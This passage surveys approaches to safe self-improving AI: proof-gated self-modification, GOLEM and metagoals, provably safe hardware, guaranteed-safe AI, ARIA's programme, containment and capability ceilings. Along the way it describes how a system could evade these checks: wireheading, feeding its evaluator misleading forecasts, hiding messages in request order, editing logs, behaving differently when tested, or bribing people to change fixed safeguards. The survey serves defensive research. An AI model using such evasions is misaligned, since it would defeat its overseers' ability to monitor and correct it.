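If *T* could prove, for every valve, that the valve is safe to open whenever *T* proves it safe, then *T* would therefore prove that every valve is safe, including one that floods the tank, and the gate would accept anything. A sound theory, one that proves only true statements, cannot prove line 2.

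Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the "Löbian obstacle". It can arise even when the successor is safe. If *T* is sound, line 2 is true, and a person who trusts *T* has good reason to approve the successor. But the agent cannot prove line 2, so a gate that requires proof rejects the successor. A Gödel machine can face the same obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new software will find later.

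### Three generations of weaker theories

An agent can still vouch for a theory weaker than its own. Start with *T*₀, ordinary arithmetic for example, and build two stronger theories on top of it:

*T*₁ = *T*₀ plus "if *T*₀ proves *p*, then *p*" for every *p*

*T*₂ = *T*₁ plus "if *T*₁ proves *p*, then *p*" for every *p*

The first agent reasons in *T*₂ and can approve a second agent that reasons in *T*₁, because *T*₂ contains the missing line 2 for *T*₁. The second agent can approve a third that reasons in *T*₀, for the same reason. The third can run the plant, but it cannot approve another agent that reasons in *T*₀, so any successor must use a weaker theory. Later agents may have faster hardware and better search methods, but they reason in weaker mathematics than the agents that built them and may have to refuse safe actions that their predecessors could have approved.

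Developers could start the agent at a much higher level. At level one billion, it could go through the billion self-modifications that Yudkowsky wanted in 2008. But developers would have to choose the number in advance, and every such modification would use up a level, however small the improvement.

An endless chain of theories, each proving that the next can be trusted, would remove the limit. But Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that the theories in any such chain must include false statements about the ordinary whole numbers, even if they contain no contradiction. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with what he called the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to press a button at some point. The agent can prove that the button will still get pressed if it leaves the job to its successor, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and none of them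 ever presses the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered leaving the level as an unspecified number κ, a method they called parametric polymorphism. An agent and its successor can then run the same code, because their proofs have to work for any value of κ. Inside each proof, however, κ is still a finite number that falls by one with each generation, so the guarantee is weaker and the agent never establishes full trust in its successors.

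Another way around the obstacle is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor's reasoning without asserting line 2 outright. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. But if each generation independently has a 99.9% chance of being sound, the chance that 1,000 in a row are sound is only about 37%.

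Developers could also keep one part of the system unchanged and have it check every new version, so that no version has to verify its successor's judgement. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's post about this research, favoured assuming such a "fixed meta level". The commenter thought this might make good properties easier to prove while still letting the rest of the system become very powerful. However, the fixed part cannot improve, so its developers have to get it right at the start.

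### GOLEM: a fixed frame around a changing system

Ben Goertzel, who in 2012 had argued for slow self-improvement with close human involvement, also designed a system with a fixed part. He wanted to prevent "goal drift", his term in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008) for an accidental shift in goals over many rewrites. Yudkowsky also feared such a shift.

In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) proposed a "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture", a framework that can fit around many different AI systems. He argued informally that such a system may keep its original goals while becoming radically more intelligent. He hoped it would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

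Goertzel's *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) had already described the parts of a framework like this. The title comes from a friend's joke that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals.

| Part | What it does | Can the system replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores possible future worlds, including the system's own internal state, by how well they fulfil the goal | No, it sits outside the system |
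| Historical Repository | Stores past states, actions and observations | No, but it gains new records |
| Searcher | Looks for new programs | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
| Operating Program | Controls what the system does | Yes |
| Tester | Grades Predictors on how well they would have forecast the past | No |
| Metaprogram | Chooses among candidates and divides computing time | No |

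Suppose such a system manages a city's water supply. The Goal Evaluator gives a score of 1 to a future with clean water throughout, 0.5 to one with interruptions and 0 to one with contamination. The Predictor estimates the chances of these futures under the current Operating Program at 60%, 30% and 10%, for an expected score of 0.75. The Searcher then proposes a new program with chances of 70%, 20% and 10%. Its expected score is 0.8, so the Metaprogram installs it.

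The Metaprogram replaces the other parts in a similar way. It judges a new Searcher by the quality of the programs the Searcher finds, and a new Predictor by the Tester's grades. The Tester measures how accurate the forecasts are, and the Predictor and the Goal Evaluator together estimate how well a program will achieve the original goal.

### Would the goals persist?

Goertzel made preserving the frame part of the goal. If a candidate program would remove the Tester or alter the Goal Evaluator, the current Goal Evaluator lowers the scores of the resulting futures before the program runs, because they lack the original frame. He conjectured that the frame would provably survive if the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware, but he had only a partial proof when he published the post.

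The argument is plausible, but a lot depends on how much weight the frame gets. If losing the frame subtracts 0.1 points from a candidate's score and getting around it adds 0.2, the candidate still comes out 0.1 points ahead. Developers could give the frame overriding weight, but then the system might put protecting its own machinery ahead of clean water.

The forecasts can also be wrong. If the new water program really has a 60% chance of clean water and a 20% chance of contamination, its true score is 0.7, and the Metaprogram has made things worse by installing it. Searching widely makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the Searcher finds 1,000 candidates that each have a true score of 0.73, slightly below the current program's 0.75, and the Predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best-looking candidate will typically appear to score about 0.795 by luck alone,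 so the Metaprogram will replace the current program with a worse one.

The Tester offers limited protection because it can only use past data. Two Predictors may fit the whole record equally well, and so get the same grade, yet forecast different behavior when the system gains an ability it has never had before, which is when the forecast matters most for safety.

Goertzel thought the Goal Evaluator was the hard part. It has to keep the spirit of the original goal while changing the details as the world changes, and people disagree about what the spirit of a goal is. If developers build the Goal Evaluator the same way as the rest of the system, it needs its own evaluator, and so on, until the chain ends with a person or fixed code. He considered basing the Goal Evaluator on the combined wishes of humanity. But the AI would influence those wishes, so he expected such a system to drift unpredictably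 away from people's original goals.

A reader, Tim Tyler, commented that Goertzel should first prove that the system would not "wirehead" itself, meaning get high scores by interfering with whatever produces them. Goertzel replied that the system could do this only by changing the frame or the Goal Evaluator, so a proof that these survive would be enough. But a system could leave the Goal Evaluator intact and give it bad information. If the Goal Evaluator depends on the Predictor's descriptions of the future, dangerous programs will get high scores when the Predictor leaves out contamination. The Tester would detect this only if the omission also made the Predictor worse at forecasting the past.

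### Metagoals

By 2024 Goertzel no longer thought that fixed parts would work in systems at or above the human level. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argued that the adaptable parts of such a system will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might persuade or bribe people or other AI systems to change the parts it cannot change itself. Both objections apply to his earlier frame.

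He proposed giving the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. Under "goal stability", the system keeps its top-level goals while everything else about it changes. Under "moderated goal evolution", those goals may change too, but only at a modest pace. In the simplest version, the metagoal stays fixed. More flexible versions let the metagoal evolve gradually, and eventually let the measure of what counts as gradual evolve too.

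The mathematics represents the system at each stage as a probability distribution over its possible states. Self-modification is a function *F* that turns the distribution at one stage into the distribution at the next. A distribution *x* is a fixed point if *F*(*x*) = *x*, meaning that further self-modification leaves it unchanged.

For goal stability, Goertzel relies on the contraction mapping theorem. *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that

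*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*) for all *x* and *y*,

where *d* measures how far apart two versions of the system are. Applying *F* repeatedly then leads to a fixed point. If *c* is 0.9 and the first self-modification moves the system by 1 unit, the second moves it by at most 0.9, the third by at most 0.81, and the total can never exceed 10.

This shows that the changes shrink toward zero, but the system may end up far from where it began. A contraction has only one fixed point and converges to it from every starting point, so two systems with different initial goals but the same *F* end up the same. The original goals survive only if the self-modification process leads back to them. Developers who want to use the theorem for safety therefore have to get that process right, because choosing good initial goals is not enough.

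For moderated goal evolution, Goertzel uses either the same theorem or one by Juliusz Schauder. Schauder's theorem guarantees a fixed point if *F* is continuous and maps a convex, compact set to itself. Roughly, similar versions of the system must have similar successors, and self-modification must keep the system within a limited region. There may be many fixed points, and the theorem gives no general method for finding one. Goertzel therefore turns to approximate methods, which search for a point that *F* moves by less than a chosen distance. One lays a grid over the possibilities, tests the grid points and refines the grid where a solution seems likely. With 10 divisions along each of 100 dimensions, the first grid alone has more than 10¹⁰⁴ points. Goertzel intends this approach for minds with ample resources, and discusses using machine learning to speed it up.

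Limiting the pace of change does not limit the total change. If each new version replaces 1% of the remaining original priorities, only about 5% of them are left after 300 versions. The most flexible metagoals are even riskier, because a system that can revise how it measures change might come to treat losing interest in human correction as a minor adjustment.

Goertzel suggests mixing the two approaches. The system would let its goals evolve when that seems feasible and hold them steady when it is very uncertain, and in some circumstances it might "open the door wider" to faster change. The system makes that decision itself, which is a serious weakness in a safety gate. But Goertzel wants AI systems to develop into forms their earlier versions could not understand, and he accepts that this rules out absolute guarantees. He only sketches his proofs and says the problem has no full solution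 that is both general and realistic. He recommends that researchers start experimenting with metagoals in existing systems.

### Proof and estimation compared

If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never adopts a rewrite that lowers its expected utility, but it may go a very long time without adopting any. GOLEM can change itself as soon as the Searcher finds something promising, but some of the changes will be mistakes. When a reader of the 2010 post asked how the two compared, Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible". He said that his own design could use ordinary, imperfect search methods, but admitted that it was unclear how much he would have to assume about them to prove anything interesting.

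In earlier practical work, Schmidhuber had used a less demanding test, the "success-story algorithm", which let a program modify itself and later undid changes that had not been followed by faster reward. It needs no proof, but it detects a bad change only after the program has run with it, which is too late if the change does serious harm. Later researchers have tried to use statistical tests to put known limits on such errors.

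Both designs discard a failed candidate and keep searching. Unlike Yudkowsky's counter, neither alerts a person, even if the system has just tried thousands of ways to remove a safeguard. A developer could add an alert to either design, and it might be more informative than a bare count of improvements, since the rejected candidates would show which safeguards keep blocking the search.

Both designs also need someone to write the goal down. A neural network's behaviour depends on billions of trained parameters, and its goal is not written in its code. Developers can write a separate evaluator and accept only the changes that it scores well, but this preserves the evaluator's goal, and the network may be pursuing a different one that also scores well. Other researchers have proposed proving limits on what a system does in a modelled world. This would not require identifying the system's goals,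 but the model of the world would have to be accurate enough to trust.

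## Omohundro's scaffolding and the programme of provable safety

Steve Omohundro's *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) proposed developing AI the way ancient builders made stone arches. A half-built arch falls down, so they laid the stones over a wooden form and removed it once the arch could stand. AI developers would build a sequence of systems, each more powerful and less restricted than the last, and each with a proof that it is safe. The early systems would help people build the later ones.

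Two years later, the computer scientist Omohundro (2015) explained in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* why he insisted on proof. He wrote that an AI that had learned human morality by trial and error might be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of that to deploy it. He held that a rigorously correct argument for safety is a mathematical proof. This claim is too strong, because the case for an aircraft's safety also depends on measurements, which no proof can replace. But proof did have a good record in computing. After a division error in its Pentium chip cost Intel $475 million, the company began to verify its hardware with formal methods, which prove that a design meets a precise specification.

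### Restrictions on the first systems

Omohundro gives four examples of restrictions for the early systems and says only that they make safety simpler to specify. Each does so by removing something the specification would otherwise have to describe.

| Restriction | What the specification can leave out |
|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Every other computer and device the program might reach |
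| Use no more than the allocated resources | Which ways of getting more memory, computing time or money are acceptable |
| Do not self-improve in uncontrolled ways | The behaviour of every program the system might turn itself into |
| Do not replicate autonomously | What several copies might do together |

Suppose the first system searches for mathematical proofs on one disconnected computer. It gets an hour of processor time, prints its answer and stops. The claim that it uses at most an hour is about a counter in the machine, so it can be proved without describing people or harm. The restrictions also depend on one another, since the time limit does little if the program can start ten copies with an hour each or rewrite the routine that counts the time.

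However, none of the four restrictions limits what the printed answer can contain, and people may act on it. A system could satisfy all four and still print instructions for making a poison.

### What it takes to loosen a restriction

In the 2013 version, the early systems model human values and forms of government, and construct safety proofs for less limited successors. Developers may remove a restriction once they have a proof that the successor is safe without it.

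Suppose, in an example Omohundro does not give, that the developers want their proof-searching system to read papers online. To replace the "no network" rule, they write one that allows the successor to request pages from 50 named libraries, at most 1,000 times a day, and forbids it to send anything except the address of each page. The current system writes the successor's software and looks for a proof that the software obeys the new rule. If the proof is valid, the developers switch the successor on. If the search fails, they keep the old restriction and try another design.

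The proof shows that the successor sends only page addresses to those 50 libraries, but not that these requests are harmless. A program can encode a message in the order of its requests, and anyone with access to a library's logs could read it. The developers had to judge that the new rule was an adequate replacement for the old one. A model of human values might help them, but they have no formal definition of human values against which to prove that model correct.

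The strategy therefore assumes that people can specify what counts as harm completely enough at each stage before the next one begins. That is plausible for a program on a disconnected computer, but Omohundro acknowledged in 2015 that it is harder for systems that engage directly with the world. He left his approach to those systems for later, so his plan was most detailed for the least dangerous ones.

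### Hardware that checks proofs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea from a single developer's systems to the world's computers. They start from proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before it runs the program. They want a global standard under which powerful chips run only programs that carry such proofs.

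This is practical only because a proof is easy to check, however long it took to find. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. A correct checker rejects any invalid proof, so people can use proofs from an AI system they do not trust, although the system may fail to find a proof or falsely claim that none exists. The early systems in the sequence therefore don't need to be trustworthy.

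Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to discover the algorithms, write the code and prove that the code meets its specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would translate what it had learned into ordinary code. The finished program would generally be that code rather than the network, which looks too messy to verify. It is unclear whether anyone could translate a large language model this way without losing most of its abilities.

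They would also put physical devices under "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a specification before the device carries it out. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it by drone. The design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety. But proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a formal account of human biology far more complete than any that exists.

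Tegmark and Omohundro would make chips and chip factories among the first things to secure, partly because whoever controls them can limit how fast frontier AI advances. The conditional rule would then apply to the whole industry. They compare it to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the decision automatically.

They suggest starting with easier specifications, such as one under which nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But this specification doesn't require the credentials to be hard to guess. By their own account, the code meant to prevent unauthorized launches of US nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years. A system proven to meet the specification would still have accepted that code from anyone who guessed it.

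### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro were also among the 17 researchers who set out a more general framework the next year. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. An ordinary software proof relates a program's inputs to its outputs, but most harms are outcomes in the world, so the proof needs a model that connects the two. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than the developers expect to happen.
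- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of an accident with more than ten deaths stay below one in a million per year. Ideally, a society would choose such limits by collective deliberation.
- The *verifier* produces evidence, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system obeys the specification for every input. A weaker one is a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. An even weaker one is an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier gets more computing time, but whose current error may be unknown.

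Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss evidence gathered without a formal verifier. Developers can run ordinary tests, have experts try to make the system fail, or study its parts. If two detectors each miss one danger in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. All such evidence assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. A system that recognizes tests would break that assumption, and ordinary users can too. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect model-based guarantees to become more important as AI systems become more dangerous.

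### A proof for a cold store

Suppose an AI system runs the cooler in a vaccine store. Each minute it switches the cooler on or off, and it tries to use electricity when the price is low. The vaccines must stay between 2°C and 8°C.

The world model describes how the temperature *T* can change in one minute. The store warms by 0 to 0.2 degrees with the cooler off and cools by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees with it on. The engineers have never measured a rise of more than 0.15, so 0.2 leaves a margin. During the minute, *T* stays between its starting and final values. The specification requires 2 ≤ *T* ≤ 8 at every moment.

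A simple monitor can overrule the AI. It forces the cooler on when *T* is above 7.8 and off when *T* is below 2.3. Now suppose that *T* is within the limits at the start of a minute:

1. If *T* is above 7.8, the cooler is on, and *T* ends between 7.5 and 7.9.
2. If *T* is below 2.3, the cooler is off, and *T* ends between 2.0 and 2.5.
3. Otherwise the AI chooses. It can raise *T* to 8.0 at most or lower it to 2.0 at least.

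In every case, *T* is within the limits at the end of the minute, so the next minute also starts within them and the same argument applies. The store therefore stays within the limits forever if it starts within them.

Engineers often express such a proof as a barrier function. Here it could be *B*(*T*) = (*T* − 2)(*T* − 8), which is positive only outside the limits. The proof shows that no permitted step can take *B* from zero or below to above zero. For a power grid, the function may be too complicated to write by hand, but developers can train a neural network to serve as the barrier function and then check that it has the required property.

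The argument does not depend on how the AI makes its choice, so the guarantee would hold without a new proof even if the company installed a far more capable successor. That is a great advantage for a gate, since most tests become harder to trust as the system gets cleverer. But the advantage lasts only while the successor can do nothing except flip the switch. If the company also lets it send messages to staff, the world model has to include what staff might do when they read them.

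The proof also doesn't apply when the model's assumptions are violated. If someone props the door open and the store warms by 0.5 degrees a minute, the temperature can rise from 7.8 to 8.3 degrees before the monitor acts. The specification doesn't cover the electricity bill or the wear on the cooler from switching it every minute.

Engineers can widen the model to allow for thermometer error, but this leaves the AI less room to choose. If the thermometer may be wrong by 0.3 degrees either way, the monitor has to step in at readings of 7.5 and 2.6, which reduces the range in which the AI has a free choice from 5.5 degrees to 4.9. The open door is a harder problem. If the store can keep warming while the cooler runs, no monitor setting will keep it in range, so its safety cannot be proved. The engineers must then fit a door that closes itself, or accept a probability of staying in range that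 depends on how often people leave the door open.

### The model and the world

Critics object that a proof like this applies to the model and the specification, not to the world, and defenders of the approach agree. Nora Ammann, who directs a British programme on provable safety, writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. Proofcraft (2026), a verification company, finished proving in August 2026 that the seL4 operating-system kernel keeps applications isolated from one another on a widely used type of Arm processor, and it states that the result depends on a published list of assumptions.

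Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, points out that proofs do not protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then ran its own tests on the verified code and found more flaws. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

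The gap is more dangerous with a powerful AI system than these cases suggest. A system that tries many plans, as GOLEM's Searcher does, will sometimes find one that passes only because the model omits the harm the plan would do. The cold store's AI could not do this because it had no way to affect the door.

Defenders reply that tests rest on assumptions too, and that a formal proof at least forces developers to state theirs. People can then audit the specification and the assumptions, which is easier than auditing billions of parameters. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also proposes checking during operation whether observations still fit the model. In the cold store, a jump from 5.0 to 5.5 degrees in a minute would show that the model was wrong and, at that rate, leave five more minutes before the store reached 8 degrees. A jump from 7.8 to 8.3 would show the error only after the store had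 passed 8 degrees.

Evidence also suggests that formally verified software can withstand attack. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme that built verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

These replies are convincing for software and for machines whose physics engineers understand well, but much weaker for a system that advises governments or runs a company. If the world model allowed for everything people might do in response, almost any action would look possibly catastrophic, and the verifier would reject useful systems along with dangerous ones. If developers narrow the model until a system passes, the guarantee again depends on what they left out.

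### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the framework into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

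Nine teams began work on applications in 2025. One wanted to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), grid operators had not adopted AI methods for this because the methods lacked safety guarantees. A proof of safety might let operators use AI that they would otherwise reject, at least in this case.

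In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its competition for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

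It also dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than open access to a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely.

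This is a large retreat from the conditional rule. A gatekeeper would have made an AI system's release depend on a proof about that system. Most of the new work proves properties of other software, so that it can withstand attacks by AI systems that developers have released without such a proof.

By late 2026 ARIA had awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA was still building and testing its toolkit. Among the physical applications, it gives the most detailed results for a project on medicine supply chains. The project team had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the supply process, and was working with companies to test possible uses. ARIA does not describe any AI system already operating under a quantitative guarantee.

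The verifier has improved much faster than the other two parts. People needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that in late 2026 a Google DeepMind team used AI agents to prove that the compiled code of Signal's encryption library matches its specification. The agents wrote more than six million lines of proof and asked people to review about 1% of the code.

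The agents also helped draft the specification. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. If the same system writes both the specification and the proof, the proof will not reveal what the specification omits.

Dalrymple no longer expects full assurance in time. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told *The Guardian* in January 2026 that economic pressure made it unlikely that the science needed to rely on advanced AI would arrive soon enough. He called controlling and mitigating the downsides "the next best thing".

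## Testing behind barriers and staying below a capability ceiling

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe have to run it to see what it does, which may be dangerous. As Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote in *The AGI Containment Problem*, "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." They proposed testing inside a container, meaning extra software around and beneath the AI that stops it from breaking rules its developers rely on. They wanted containers ready before anyone built an AGI, because they thought the first one might emerge unexpectedly from a design for narrower tasks.

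Their example is a system that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. To the system, a bug is just another part of the game, so it will use any bug that brings more points. Human players have already used bugs to run their own code inside the game. A very capable system might end up running code on the researchers' server to raise its score, without any hostile aim.

### What a container protects

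A container has to protect the outside world from the system and preserve what Babcock and colleagues call the "integrity of observations". Suppose researchers check a log to find out whether a system deletes files without permission. If the system can edit the log, a clean log is not evidence of good behavior. Most of the requirements in the 2016 paper serve at least partly to protect observations.

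| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| No unintended inputs or outputs | The system affects or learns from things the researchers don't know about |
| Logs and debugging data that the system cannot alter | Researchers see what the system chooses to show them |
| Tripwires that the system cannot remove or study | The system keeps running after a danger sign |
| Repeatable runs | Nobody can reproduce strange behaviour to study it |
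| A full reset after each test | One test affects the next |
| Isolation between simultaneous tests | Results that look independent are not |

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) pointed out in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that physically disconnecting a system from the network is not enough, because it does not protect the tests or the monitoring. They also found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They recommended several dissimilar layers of containment, so that one flaw would not compromise all of them.

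Stronger containers are less convenient for developers. "Light" containment is about as much trouble as adding a software library, "medium" containment slows the work noticeably, and "heavy" containment might limit the system to answering a few yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues doubted that competing developers would accept the heavy kind. To choose a level, developers must also estimate how capable the system is before running the tests that would measure it. In their 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues therefore called for a container that stays secure even if the system turns out to be much more intelligent than expected. Developers were still failing to meet this requirement in some evaluations in 2026.

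The 2017 paper says that containment is not a long-term solution. Containment gives researchers a place to develop systems that learn what people value, or that help their creators find and fix faults. A system with both properties would not need a container, but developers are unlikely to build one correctly on the first try. Containment can also conflict with teaching a system human values. Hiding information about people makes a system less able to manipulate its testers, but a system learning human values needs much of that information.

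### From behaviour inside to behaviour outside

Even a perfect container with accurate logs only shows what the system did inside it. To use those logs as a safety measure, developers must assume that behaviour inside the container predicts behaviour outside. That assumption can fail whether or not the system knows it is being tested, though a system that does know will probably try to pass, as Babcock and colleagues noted.

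Suppose a system completes 300 tasks in a container and does no harm. If it did harm in 1% of such tasks, a clean run would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰), so the researchers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. The company then releases the system and lets it make payments, which the container blocked. If a fifth of customers' tasks involve a payment, the tests don't cover that fifth, and the upper limit on the overall harm rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. A stricter container makes the test safer but leaves out more of what the system will later do. The researchers could add a simulated payment service, but they would have to assume that the system treats it like a real one.

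According to *AI Sandboxes* (2026), sandbox results support claims only about the conditions that the testers modelled, measured, contained and audited. Even small omissions matter. For example, a complete record of the forces a robot applied may not show that its touch is safe if the sensor's calibration file is missing.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proves which actions the containing layer will let an AI agent perform, so it does not rely on inference from the agent's behaviour. Like the proof for the cold store, this proof holds however capable the agent is. It does not cover bugs in the underlying operating system or hardware, and it gives developers no reason to loosen the container.

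### Turchin's safe operating level

Another option is never to build a system that the barriers can't hold. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, accepts that containment will eventually fail and that it cannot hold a superintelligence. But *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) argues that containment could hold a system of roughly human ability and keep it from becoming superintelligent. Turchin compares this to a nuclear power plant, where most of the defences keep the chain reaction at a steady level, because the concrete shell would be a poor defence against a full nuclear explosion. He would likewise concentrate on preventing unlimited self-improvement.

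The comparison is helpful partly because it shows that AI developers lack a measure like the reactor engineer's *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out when *k* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1. Detectors pick up growth early, and operators have time to respond because a small share of the neutrons arrive seconds late. At *k* = 1.001, power would nearly triple in about a tenth of a second without these delayed neutrons, but with them it takes about a minute. Turchin suggests that a slow question-answering system, which people use like a library, could play the part of the delayed neutrons, but he has no equivalent of *k*.

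He guesses that a system equal to about ten people working together would be safe and that one equal to more than 1,000 would not. He takes the figure of ten from the number of people a boss typically controls in a small organisation, and calls it a "rather intuitive bet". It is hard to see how anyone would test whether a system equals ten people, because how much ten people can add depends on the task. Ten translators can translate ten times as many pages as one, but ten mathematicians may still fail to prove a theorem that none of them could prove alone.

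Turchin also describes the ceiling in terms of IQ, though he admits that IQ does not extend in a straight line to more complex minds. He says the important thing is a combination of particular skills, knowledge of the world and general problem-solving, and that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. It also matters what people connect the system to. An autopilot, for example, is dangerous because it controls a heavy car. If he is right, a ceiling on intelligence alone could not mark the safe level.

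His limit on use is easier to apply. He calls each use of the full system, such as answering one question, a "tick". If each tick carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a catastrophic error, the chance of avoiding such an error is about 90% over 1,000 ticks (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) but only 37% over 10,000. Developers should therefore save the strongest system for problems that need it. They might use it once to write a narrow program that searches for life-extending drugs, then run that program as often as they like.

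Ticks are easy to count, but someone also has to know the risk per tick. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that this risk is no higher than 1 in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 runs without a catastrophe. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, those runs would have a 95% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. These figures illustrate the difficulty that Babcock and colleagues described. Turchin proposes testing less intelligent systems, but developers must then assume that the results carry over to the stronger one.

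He hopes that many weak barriers will add up to a strong one. If 30 independent barriers each have a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is only about 4%. However, he reports Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying the probabilities this way, because a powerful enough agent may get past every barrier. If there is a 30% chance that the system is capable enough to do that, adding more barriers cannot bring the risk below 30%. The approach therefore still depends on keeping the system below the capability ceiling.

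### Drexler's limits on information

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to limit what a system knows without limiting its intelligence. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) separates the ability to learn from competence. An infant can learn any human language but does not know one yet. Similarly, a system could be a superhuman learner and still know nothing about people or politics, so it could not make specific plans about them.

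He assumes that developers already have an AI that can improve other AI systems, and that they cannot read what it has learned. They then take four steps:

1. They set this AI to write the smallest program that can still learn well. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length.) Facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, so the small program leaves them out. It cannot guess them either, since nothing in mathematics reveals whether people speak Chinese or Klingon.
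2. They train copies of the program on material they have chosen and audited, such as aerodynamics. Drexler calls this "knowledge metering".
3. They shrink each trained copy again, so that it keeps only what its speciality needs.
4. They restart the copy from the same saved state for each task, so that it does not build up knowledge from one task to the next.

Developers control and record what goes into the system, so nobody has to understand how it works inside, which is a big advantage. But the amount of information is a poor guide to danger. Gigabytes of data on air turbulence reveal little about human beings, while a request to design a wheelchair ramp reveals something about their size, strength and needs. Drexler acknowledged that what a system could infer from informal samples of world knowledge "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

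The specialists also have to work together to be useful. In his design for an engineering system, one component discusses requirements with the user and others receive only a physical specification. He warned that safe components can form a risky system, so developers need to judge the combination as well as each part. He did not settle where the "thresholds of dangerous agency" lie.

The scheme also needs a trustworthy AI to start from. Drexler assumes that an AI becomes able to improve AI systems before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that developers can return to a version saved before any trouble began and take a different route. He presents the approach as a temporary way to gain time for research and perhaps to get superhuman help with it. Since then, developers have mostly done the opposite, training general models on a vast range of human writing.

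### A zone between useful and catastrophic

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, replaces a single capability scale with a space that has one dimension for each capability. Some combinations of capabilities are enough to deliver much of the benefit people hope for from superintelligence, and some are enough to cause a catastrophe. The "Goldilocks Zone" contains systems capable enough to deliver that benefit but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz acknowledges that the zone's existence is a conjecture.

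One example is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It must understand the scientific literature, design experiments and correct faults while the experiments run, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or know enough about computers to copy itself elsewhere.

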